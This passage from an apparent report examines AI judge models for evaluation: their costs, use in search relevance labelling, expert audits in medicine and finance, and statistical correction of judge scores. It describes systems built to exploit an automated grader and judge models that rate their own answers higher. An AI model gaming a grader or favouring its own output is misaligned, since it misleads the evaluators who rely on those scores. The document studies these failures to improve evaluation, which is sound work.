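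For a small study, labour can cost more than self-hosting saves. If setting up the eight-GPU server takes $1,600 of an engineer's time, it takes about 206,000 calls to recover that cost through savings over GPT-6.1 Sol. The hypothetical evaluation with 600,000 calls would take 33 hours on the server and cost about $2,900 including setup, compared with $6,000 through the API. A single pass over 1,000 items costs $10 through the API, so self-hosting it would not save money.

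Buying hardware saves money only for heavy users. Suppose the eight-GPU server costs $400,000, lasts four years and costs $4 an hour to power and house. That comes to about $15.40 for every hour of those four years. To pay less than they would for GPT-6.1 Sol, its owner would need to make about 13.5 million judge calls a year, or run more than 22 evaluations of that size.

Many academics do not pay these prices directly. Salinas and colleagues used computing time at a centre in Karlsruhe, and German taxpayers covered some of the cost. Researchers elsewhere may have no such access, so not everyone can run these judges as easily, even though the weights are free.

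An open-weight judge can also be expensive when researchers make more calls than they need. Schmidt and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B assess search results for 97 queries, which took about 45,000 calls with up to ten documents each. At public API rates, the tokens would have cost $360.91, or about 0.8 cents per call and $3.72 per query. When the researchers kept only half of the judgments, the cost fell to $1.87 per query and the ranking of systems hardly changed.

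### New developers, new hosts

Open-weight judging also depends on companies, because few organisations can afford to train a capable model. The four fine-tuned judges that Huang, Bu and colleagues tested were all derived from Meta's LLaMA models. Salinas and colleagues used seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google in their search. By 2026 the choice was wider, and the eight open-weight judges in the study by Norman and colleagues came from eight developers, five of them Chinese.

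Hosting was much more concentrated in that study, where Norman and colleagues accessed seven of the eight open-weight judges through one company, Fireworks. A change to Fireworks's software could have affected all seven at once. Using a host also means sending it the test data and paying its fees, so the user gives up much of the benefit of downloading the weights.

A company that hosts an open-weight judge still has less power than the owner of a proprietary one. Other companies can offer the same model, which limits what any one of them can charge. A user who suspects that the host has changed the model can download the weights, rerun a sample of items and compare the verdicts.

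The developers' power comes mainly from deciding what to release next. If Alibaba or Moonshot stopped publishing weights, researchers could keep using the files they already had, but they would be judging new models with old judges. The results of Singh, Xu and colleagues suggest that those judges would gradually become less accurate.

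## Search evaluation, where the judge is also part of the system

A search engine estimates how relevant each document is to a query, and a judge model that labels documents to test the engine does nearly the same job. Developers can therefore build the judge into the engine, and the judge then partly evaluates its own output. Using a panel of judges or an open-weight judge doesn't prevent this, because developers can build those in too.

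### Queries, documents and labels

An offline test of a search engine needs a set of queries, a collection of documents and relevance labels, which record how well a document answers a query. Traditionally, trained people assign the labels. A common scale runs from 0, for a passage that has nothing to do with the query, to 3, for one that is devoted to it and contains the exact answer. The test then checks whether the engine puts highly labelled documents near the top, often with a score called nDCG:

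$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{best possible DCG}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the label of the document in position $i$, and $k$ is the number of top results scored. Documents lower down contribute less, and an nDCG of 1 means no ranking could score higher.

Nobody can label every document for every query, so TREC, a series of evaluation campaigns sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses pooling. Research groups run their systems on the same queries, and NIST's assessors label the top documents from those systems. According to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), under some conditions the labels can also be useful for testing systems that did not contribute to the pool. This reuse spreads the cost of human labelling over years of research.

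### GPT-4 as Bing's labeller

Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of its offline tests since late 2022, as Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) report in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. To choose a model and prompt, they used feedback from searchers who had marked the results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad. The feedback gave them about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, which they could also use to test human labellers.

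| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers tested 42 rewordings of one prompt on an older TREC collection, and Cohen's kappa with the official labels ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. They could not tell from the wording which versions would do well. But human assessors also disagree. Two groups of trained assessors who labelled the same documents in another TREC collection had a kappa of 0.52.

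Microsoft also used GPT-4's labels to retrain parts of Bing's ranking system, and reports that this yielded about six months' worth of improvement in a single step. GPT-4 was now helping to both build and measure Bing. Thomas and colleagues do not say whether people or the model measured that improvement. They acknowledge that Bing could become tuned to the model's quirks, but their data suggested this was not yet a problem.

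Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the items the model recently labeled, and a team investigates any change in how often the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors. Outsiders can't repeat these checks because Microsoft controls the search engine, the in-house version of GPT-4 and the searchers' feedback.

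### UMBRELA and the TREC campaigns

Microsoft's study did not include reusable software, so *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the method in an open-source tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt instructs the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy the passage is, then to return a label from 0 to 3.

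UMBRELA relabelled passages from five TREC campaigns between 2019 and 2023. Its labels for individual passages agreed only modestly with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.31 to 0.37. But the two sets of labels produced very similar rankings of the competing systems, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.94. Some of the disagreements may have been human errors. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", for example, an assessor gave the top label to a passage about the Thai flag.

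Wrong labels can largely cancel out, as the changed verdicts did in Yorke's reruns of GPT-4.1, but only if the errors affect all systems about equally. A system that uses the judge to choose its results will tend to return passages that the judge overrates, so the errors in its labels won't cancel out.

TREC adopted UMBRELA in 2024 for a campaign on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and writes an answer from them. People labelled passages for 27 of the 301 queries without the tool's help. The ranking of systems based on these labels and the ranking based on UMBRELA's had a tau of 0.89. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for measuring a system's overall performance.

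In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) disputed this using the same data. The high tau came partly from easy comparisons between strong and weak systems. Among the top 20 systems it was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in roughly a quarter of pairs. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) also notes that in TREC evaluations generally, adding more varied systems can raise the correlation even if the judge can't distinguish between the best ones. Some of the disagreement in 2024 could be chance, because people had labelled only 27 queries, but disagreement about the top systems matters because new research usually has to show an improvement over them.

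### How an accurate judge can stop measuring quality

Clarke and Dietz's deeper objection is that a judge can't test systems that contain it. Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, develops this into an account of how a whole field could be misled:

1. Researchers compare a judge with people on the systems of the day, most of which don't contain a judge. The rankings agree, so researchers accept the judge.
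2. Developers discover that the judge also improves their systems. They use it to reorder search results, filter training data or label new training data.
3. A leaderboard scores the new systems with the same judge or a similar one, so a system's score partly reflects its access to the judge's signal.
4. Systems that match the judge closely rise in the ranking, even if people would find others more useful, and companies and researchers adopt them.
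5. The evidence that the judge is accurate still comes from the older systems, so the leaderboard continues to look sound.

A small invented example shows how this could happen. Someone searches for "why does my bicycle chain slip", and the engine finds four pages, in this order:

| Page | Human label | Judge's label | Did people label it last year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: a forum post that bluntly names the cause | 3 | 2 | Yes |
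| Q: a history of the bicycle chain | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| R: a repair guide | 3 | 3 | No |
| S: a shop page that repeats the question and lists chains for sale | 1 | 3 | No |

The engine shows only the first two pages. Its developer then adds the judge as a last step, which moves R and S to the top. A rival engine that doesn't use the judge shows R and P.

| Results shown | nDCG with human labels | nDCG with the judge's labels |
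|---|---|---|
| P, Q (before adding the judge) | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| R, S (after adding the judge) | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| R, P (the rival) | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The engine's score from the judge rises from 0.54 to 1.00, but people find its results no better. The engine also overtakes the rival, whose results people would prefer. Checking the judge against last year's human labels doesn't reveal the problem, because they cover only P and Q, which the judge ranks in the right order. To discover the judge's mistake about S, someone has to read a page that the old systems never showed.

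The judge can also limit progress when it isn't part of the system being evaluated. If a new engine finds a relevant document that the judge wrongly labels irrelevant, the engine loses points for a correct result. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* describes this as a ceiling, since no system can score better than the model that produced the labels.

Dietz argues that the usual safeguards don't last. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, explains that developers can train a system against a panel as easily as against one judge, and that rewording a prompt doesn't change what the model recognises as relevant. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) runs UMBRELA's prompt on open-weight models, but these don't solve the problem either, because developers can download them too.

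### Real improvements and inflated scores

Using a judge inside a search system often improves the results for people too. When Clarke and Dietz reordered the results of each system from the 2024 campaign by UMBRELA's labels, scores based on human labels consistently rose. One of their team's own entries had reordered a standard system's results with a different judging prompt, which moved it from 9th to 4th place under human assessment. Banning judges from search systems would therefore lose real improvements.

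When Clarke and Dietz also scored the reordered systems with UMBRELA, twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95, close to perfect, but their scores from human labels were only 0.68 to 0.72. Among the top 60 systems, the tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning the rankings ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. The top-five result is weak evidence, and the inflated scores are much stronger, because it covers only five systems whose UMBRELA scores were probably almost tied.

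This was an extreme case, since every system used exactly the labels that later graded it. The effects were mixed when systems were less closely tied to the grader. The entry that rose to 4th place with human labels came 3rd with UMBRELA's, so its score was hardly inflated. Another entry, which the team designed to exploit automatic grading, came 5th with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human labels. It used GPT-4o, the model behind UMBRELA, but with different prompts, so keeping the exact prompt secret would not have prevented the exploit.

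There is less evidence that the whole field is drifting in this way. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 campaign replaced the single judge with a panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open-weight models. The three retrieval systems that people ranked highest all used a text-generating model as part of the search, but the panel did not inflate their scores. It gave the leader 0.676, compared with 0.693 from human labels, and its top five included four of the people's top five. These systems may not have used judges similar enough to the panel to benefit. Dietz's first two steps have happened, and experiments show that the third can, but the later steps are still a forecast for search as a whole.

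### New human labels in every cycle

Dietz's remedy is to have people assess the current systems in every evaluation cycle and to test the judge against those new labels before trusting its scores. The labels must be new because developers can train on old ones once a campaign publishes them.

The check has to cover the results of current systems, including the top-ranked ones. It also needs new queries, because old ones and their labels may have become training data. Assessors should work without seeing the judge's labels, or they may just approve them. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* page lists one fully manual assessment and others in which the assessor knew UMBRELA's label. A campaign could also enter a system designed to exploit the judge, as Clarke and Dietz's team did, and compare how the judge and human assessors rank it.

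The main obstacle is labour. In TREC's 2023 campaign on passage search, people labelled about 18,900 distinct passages for 82 queries, or roughly 230 per query. At an assumed one minute per passage, that is 315 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. The 2025 RAG queries were several sentences long, and assessors had to check how many parts of the request each passage covered, so each label probably took longer. NIST ran short of time, and its assessors covered only 22 of the 105 queries and at most three retrieval systems per research group. For the other 83 queries, a leaderboard would have to rely on the models' labels.

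People could instead do only the part that needs their judgment. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* suggests that experts list the facts a good answer must contain and that a model then checks each answer for them. The 2025 campaign tried something similar, using lists that models drafted and assessors edited. People and GPT-4.1 both checked answers from 20 systems against the same lists. GPT-4.1 credited every system with a larger share of the essential facts than people did, usually by about ten percentage points. The rankings were similar, so this approach may be good enough for comparing systems, but GPT-4.1's scores overstate how complete the answers are.

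TREC has also begun to organise tests of the judges themselves. The proposal for *TREC Auto Judge* notes that each TREC campaign picks its own judge, with little evidence that these choices are the best available. In 2026, TREC Auto-Judge asked participants to submit their judges' code by 30 September, along with rankings of anonymised systems from two of that year's campaigns, for comparison with manual labelling. Repeating this every year would test judges on current systems, as Dietz recommends. The new human labels could also help people choose a replacement when an owner retires a model, as anyone who still runs UMBRELA on GPT-4o will soon need to do.

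Fresh human labels limit a model owner's influence because people, rather than the model, make the final decision about what counts as relevant. The labels don't make the judge cheaper or keep it available. Developers will still want quick feedback between labeling campaigns, and a judge can provide it if they treat a higher score as a reason to test with people and not as proof of a better search engine.

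## Expert audits of judges in medicine and finance

AI judges in medicine and finance need a domain audit, in which qualified specialists check a judge's verdicts on a sample of items from their field. Many people can learn to label search results, but only a clinician is likely to notice a dangerous drug dose, and only someone who follows the regulator is likely to know which financial rule has replaced another.

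### How an audit works

Medicine and finance have no standard procedure for expert audits of judge models, but the better studies suggest one. Suppose a hospital wants a judge model to help it choose a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines.

1. Define the decision at stake. The hospital needs to know which chatbot gives fewer harmful answers, so testing how well the judge rates politeness would not help.
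2. Sample by topic and risk. A random sample may contain hardly any questions about overdoses, so the hospital adds extra items on rare but dangerous topics.
3. Have specialists rate the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or the chatbots' names.
4. Measure how well the specialists agree with each other.
5. Measure how well the judge agrees with the specialists on the same items.
6. Read the severe errors one by one, because an average can hide them.
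7. Set conditions for a repeat, such as a new version of the judge or a change in medical guidelines.

Step 4 comes before step 5 because it is needed to interpret the judge's result. An 80% agreement rate between a judge and specialists is poor if the specialists agree with each other 95% of the time, but about as good as anyone could expect if they agree with each other 80% of the time.

Sampling by risk can also distort the judge's overall error rate. Suppose 10% of real questions are high-risk, and the hospital audits 100 high-risk and 100 routine answers. If the judge errs on 20 of the high-risk answers and five of the routine ones, its error rate in the sample is 12.5%, but in ordinary use it would be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%. The hospital needs both the 6.5% overall rate and the 20% rate for high-risk questions.

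Even if specialists find no severe errors in $n$ randomly chosen answers, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about $3/n$, or 3% for 100 answers.

### What healthcare studies do

Most published checks are much smaller. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* searched six databases for work from January 2020 to January 2026 and found 11,727 distinct records. A keyword filter removed 11,006, and two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of the other 721. This produced 33 studies, and another 16 came from citations, preprints and conference proceedings. The filter may have missed studies that use other terms for judging.

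Of the 49 studies, 13 used no human experts to check the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. With three experts, an unusually strict one is in two of the three pairs, so a single person can greatly change the measured agreement. The experts ranged from specialists with decades of experience to graduate students, and six studies did not give their qualifications. No study tested whether a judge's verdicts stayed the same over time.

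Even the largest expert counts can overstate how many experts graded answers. The review lists 262 physicians for HealthBench, the medical chat benchmark, and 49 clinicians for MedHELM, a set of 35 medical benchmarks. But only 186 of the physicians graded answers for HealthBench's check of its judge, and MedHELM's total appears to combine 20 clinicians who rated answers with 29 who reviewed its list of medical tasks.

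The review proposes a framework called MedJUDGE, which requires stronger checks as the risk to patients rises.

| Tier | What the judge is used for | Example | Expert check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (low risk) | Research or teaching, with no direct effect on patients | Summarising literature | Specialists at one site |
| B (moderate risk) | Work that affects care indirectly, with a person verifying it | Checking summaries of patient records | Board-certified specialists at several sites |
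| C (high risk) | Decisions about a patient's care | Triage or medication alerts | Subspecialists at several institutions, with replication |

MedJUDGE recommends that institutions keep adding experts until each new one changes the measured agreement by less than 0.05, rather than use a fixed number. It also recommends preferring a judge from a different model family than the system under test, and rerunning a fixed set of cases to detect changes in the judge.

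Once a judge is in use, the MedJUDGE framework suggests a formal review if people override more than, for example, 15% of its verdicts. The paper does not derive this figure, and it describes MedJUDGE as a conceptual framework that still needs testing.

The 15% rule could be difficult to apply. HealthBench's physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, so a judge that behaved like one of them could exceed the limit if reviewers overrode every verdict they disagreed with. But reviewers who see the verdict first may accept it, as some raters in the MT-Bench study were willing to do with GPT-4's. A low override rate can therefore reflect trust in the judge rather than its accuracy, so an audit needs blind ratings. A judge that should be overridden 10% of the time will also exceed the 15% limit by chance in about 13% of batches of 20 verdicts.

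### Two measures of agreement

The review takes its baselines for expert agreement from HealthBench and MedHELM, which use different measures. HealthBench's physicians decide whether an answer meets a criterion, and the benchmark measures agreement with macro-F1. For each of the two possible verdicts, "met" and "not met",

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b}$$

where $a$ is the number of items to which both raters gave that verdict and $b$ the number to which only one did. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results.

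Suppose two physicians grade 100 items. Both say "met" for 66 and "not met" for 12, and they disagree on 22. F1 is 132/154, or 0.86, for "met" and 24/46, or 0.52, for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.69. If one physician marked 77 of the items "met", a program that always answered "met" would agree with that physician 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

The physicians in this example disagree on 22% of items. Subtracting 0.69 from 1 would wrongly give 31%. The MedJUDGE review makes this mistake with HealthBench's highest physician score, subtracting 0.73 from 1 to get a disagreement rate of 27%. It then uses that rate to justify letting a chain of judges in Tier A err up to 30% of the time.

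In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had clinicians score answers from 1 to 5 and used an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares real differences between answers with inconsistency between raters:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_{\text{answers}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{answers}}}$$

$MS_{\text{answers}}$ is large when some answers get clearly higher scores than others, and $MS_{\text{error}}$ is large when the raters disagree about which answers should score higher. An ICC of 1 means the raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers first put each rater's scores on a common scale, so a rater's general harshness doesn't affect the ICC.

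This version of the ICC measures the reliability of the average of two raters' scores, so it is higher than the ordinary correlation between them. The clinicians' ICC of 0.43 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 between two individual clinicians.

MedHELM's judge was a panel of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The table compares the panel with the clinicians and with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar an answer is to a reference.

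| Answers | Panel with clinicians | BERTScore with clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 31 clinical notes | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 25 answers to health questions | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The evidence is too weak to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the panel surpassed agreement between clinicians and can stand in for them. The 95% confidence interval for the panel's overall result runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and on clinical notes the panel did worse than the clinicians. The comparison also favours the panel, because the researchers compared its scores with the clinicians' average, which is steadier than one clinician's score. All three judges were among the nine models that MedHELM ranked, and the researchers did not test whether the judges favoured themselves.

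### HealthBench's check of its own grader

OpenAI built HealthBench, supplies its standard grader, GPT-4.1, and reports HealthBench scores for its own models. But physicians wrote the criteria, so GPT-4.1 only decides whether an answer meets them, and outsiders can check its grades against the physicians' grades.

HealthBench's check of GPT-4.1 against physicians covers 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and one criterion, with 60,896 grades from physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives GPT-4.1's overall macro-F1 as 0.709. Across the benchmark's seven themes, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, while agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five themes and was never in the bottom third.

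The result also holds outside OpenAI. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, repeated the check on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707.

The main weakness is that the physicians' grades cover only 34 criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. HealthBench has 48,562 distinct criteria, most of them specific to one conversation. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's answers, 85% of the criteria were conversation-specific. The physicians' grades do not show how well GPT-4.1 applies such criteria.

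Overall agreement is also a poor measure of favouritism, because a judge can make as many errors as a physician but make them in favour of one company's models. Pombal and colleagues tested two other OpenAI judges on HealthBench. On criteria that an answer had failed, GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answers as those of unrelated models, while GPT-OSS 120B showed no such difference. Because the two judges differ so much, neither result can replace a test of GPT-4.1.

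A comparison with an outside grader shows no sign that GPT-4.1 is generous to OpenAI's models. Gemma 4 31B, the more lenient grader in *MeditronFO*, scored gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had, and 11.6 points higher on the benchmark's hard questions, though Gemma may be lenient towards all models.

Different graders can also react differently to the same mistake. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used HealthBench to compare medical answers with versions that contained an injected error. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on whether an answer won, tied or lost in only 56.7% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.23. Some of these disagreements are small, because one grader may record a tie where the other detects a slight difference. Adding injected errors to an audit is still useful because the auditor knows in advance what the judge should catch.

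### Judges that prefer their own medical answers

An audit can check a judge for favouritism by comparing its verdicts with those of specialists, separately for each company's models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is worth doing for every medical judge. In the study, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the sources hidden.

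Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The largest gap was for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the published figures, it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 out of 8 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a gap of only 0.97, but the other judges placed its answers second on average, so it had little room to rank them higher.

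The usual precautions of providing scoring criteria and hiding who wrote each answer made little difference. The gap averaged 1.26 places without scoring criteria, and showing the judges who had written each answer reduced it by less than a tenth of a place. The gap was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models judged simulated consultations with patients.

The study can't show which judge was right, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. Seven judges can share a bias, such as favoring longer answers. In this study, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher. Only the physicians' ratings can show whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrates its own answers or the other judges underrate them.

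### An audit in Indian financial regulation

In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) audited two judges on questions about rules from India's central bank and securities regulator. Twelve models answered 406 questions, such as how large a dividend a bank may pay. A program compared their answers with reference answers, but it could reject a correct figure because of its format.

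Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed 874 answers that the program had marked wrong and accepted 78.4% of them. Because it was also one of the twelve models being tested, Pall added a second judge, Microsoft's phi4-mini, a small model that ran on local hardware and was from a different model family than any of the twelve.

The two judges agreed on 698 of the 874 answers, or 79.9%. Pall then judged 238 answers by hand. They consisted of 174 on which the judges disagreed and a control sample of 64 on which they agreed. (The agreement figure implies 176 disagreements. Pall later corrected a few items, which probably explains the difference.)

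| The two judges | Answers checked by hand | Pall's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 174 | Gemini right on 99, phi4-mini right on 75 |
| Agreed | 64 | Both right on 57, both wrong on 7 |

The control sample shows that both judges are sometimes wrong when they agree, so an audit of only their disagreements would overstate their accuracy. Counting only the errors found in disagreements, phi4-mini made 99 errors and Gemini 75 on the 874 answers, which puts their accuracy at about 89% and 91%. If both are also wrong on 7 in every 64 answers where they agree, each made about 76 more errors, and their accuracy falls to about 80% and 83%.

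This estimate is rough, because a sample of 64 is consistent with about 40 to 150 shared errors, but without the control the auditor would have missed these errors.

Errors of this kind can change a ranking. DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last according to the matching program but tied for first when an answer counted as correct if either the program or phi4-mini accepted it. Phi4-mini had accepted ten of its 14 answers in the disputed sample, and Pall rejected seven of those ten. In an earlier manual check of 28 verdicts, every error Gemini made was to give credit for sound working that led to a wrong final answer, which is a serious fault when someone will act on the final figure.

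The audit is a better example of method than of expert consensus, because Pall wrote the questions and judged all 238 answers alone. Two volunteers, recruited from fellow students and family, rechecked 62 of the disputed answers. Their verdicts agreed fairly well with each other and with Pall's (kappas of 0.65 to 0.74). The control result depends on Pall's judgment alone.

### When specialists disagree

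Adding experts does not always produce a clear answer. In HealthBench, 94% of the cases had two physician graders. When the two disagree, there is no majority, and any verdict from the judge contradicts one of them.

Borgohain and Mariathas examined why the physicians' grades varied. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce it. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or due to chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unclear how often physicians would disagree with themselves.

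Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information they needed, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases in which the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. Auditors could reduce disagreement somewhat by supplying the missing details, but ambiguous or missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

Experts can also disagree often on the topics that matter most. The physicians split on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, where Pombal and colleagues also found stronger self-preference among judges. An audit needs extra items and specialists for such topics.

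Narrower questions produce better agreement. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) tested only whether particular facts appeared in a clinical summary. A panel of ten models agreed with the majority verdict of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, although the confidence intervals overlap.

Outside medicine, *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) examined whether chatbots had refused to help with research misconduct. Three people rated 1,000 responses and agreed closely with one another (kappas of 0.85 to 0.89). Two proprietary judges agreed with their consensus about as well.

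A hospital can't always narrow the question this way, however. A summary may contain every required fact and still recommend the wrong treatment.

### What auditors can change

Auditors who find a fault in a proprietary judge can reword the prompt, drop a criterion or send certain topics to a person, but they can't retrain the model or ensure it stays available for repeating the audit. Pall had a similar problem when rerunning the contestants, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available to anyone with a new API key.

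Researchers' strongest option is to choose another judge. *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested several models against physicians' verdicts on 997 criteria from 77 cases before picking any as judges. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B scored a balanced F1 of 0.851, level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.850 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 0.847. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.795. Physicians scored 0.756 against each other, probably because one physician's opinion is a less stable standard than the reference verdicts. The audit gave the researchers a reason to stop relying on the default grader from OpenAI, and they chose Qwen as one of their judges.

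Specialists' ratings also remain useful after the judge they were collected to test is retired. When OpenAI retires GPT-4.1, HealthBench users will need another grader. They can test replacements against the 60,896 existing grades without hiring new physicians, but only on the 34 criteria those grades cover.

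## How much human labelling a judge can save

An evaluator can correct a judge model's average score by having people rate a random sample of the items and adjusting the score by the average difference between their ratings and the judge's. This removes the judge's overall bias, whoever owns the judge, but the number of human labels it saves depends on how well the judge predicts human ratings.

### Correcting the judge's average

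Suppose a judge passes or fails $N$ answers from a chatbot, and people label $n$ of them at random. With $J$ for the judge's score and $H$ for the human one (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the corrected estimate of the human pass rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j - J_j\right)$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. As an invented example, a judge scores 10,000 answers and passes 78% of them. People label 200 of the answers, with these results:

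| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 133 | 7 |
| People fail | 17 | 43 |

In this sample, people passed 70% of the answers and the judge passed 75%. The judge's pass rate was five points too high, so the corrected pass rate is 78% − 5% = 73%.

With a poor judge, the differences vary so much that the corrected estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the usual remedy, which is to give the judge a weight $\lambda$:

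$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H_n + \lambda\left(\bar J_N - \bar J_n\right)$$

Here $\bar H_n$ and $\bar J_n$ are the human and judge averages on the labelled sample, and $\bar J_N$ is the judge's average on all items. A weight of 0 leaves the judge out, and a weight of 1 gives the first formula. The best weight in the example is about 0.75, which gives a pass rate of 72.2% with a standard error of 2.3 points. The 200 human labels alone give a standard error of 3.2 points.

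Without a judge, it would take about 390 labels to reach 2.3 points. In general, $n$ labels are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2\left(1 - n/N\right)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the human and judge scores, about 0.71 in the example. As the number of judge scores grows without limit, $n/N$ shrinks to zero and each human label becomes worth $1/(1-r^2)$ labels. That is 1.3 labels for a correlation of 0.5, about 2 for 0.7 and 5.3 for 0.9.

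Extra judge calls therefore soon stop being worth the money. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated what share of the top four results in a shopping search were relevant. With human labels for 30 queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries would give. The verdicts cost $946, or more than $50 for each labelled query saved. At Saha and colleagues' round figure of $5 per human judgment, people could label all four results for a query for $20. But 3,000 judged queries gave almost the same precision as 60,000, and at that scale each labelled query saved would cost less than $3.

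The correction also makes users less dependent on a judge's owner. If the owner retires the judge, users can have another model score the same items and still estimate the same human pass rate, though perhaps less precisely. Suppose a study needs the precision that 200 human labels would give without a judge, and judge scores are practically unlimited. With a proprietary judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with human labels, the study would need 72 human labels. Using an open-weight judge with a correlation of 0.7 would raise that to 102, an increase of 30.

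### Why high agreement is not enough

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that skipping the correction is risky even when a judge agrees closely with people. With 85% agreement, a chatbot's score can still be 15 points too high or too low. Without further evidence, the judge's ranking of two chatbots is certain only if their scores differ by more than 30 points.

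The ranking can even be reversed. Suppose the judge's answers serve as the key for a set of yes-or-no questions, and every contestant correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers differs from the key and counts as an error, so the best contestant ranks last.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies with no real difference and counted how often uncorrected judge scores produced a statistically significant one. This should happen 5% of the time. With pass-or-fail verdicts and a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers often call "almost perfect" agreement, it happened about 37% of the time in one simulation. With graded scores, false positives were most common at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, probably because even a small consistent bias can look significant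 when a judge has little random error.

Arawjo recommends correcting the judge's scores however well they seem to agree with the human labels, using at least 30 human labels for each system compared. The evaluator should adjust the judge's prompt on separate data, because a judge tuned on the labelled items will look more accurate than it is. If $r^2$ is below about 0.2, the judge adds so little that the evaluator may as well use only the human labels.

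### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much labelling a judge can save. Their theorem applies when:

- the human and judge verdicts are both pass or fail;
- people label a uniform random sample;
- the correction is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the questions;
- the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model gives a correct or acceptable answer.

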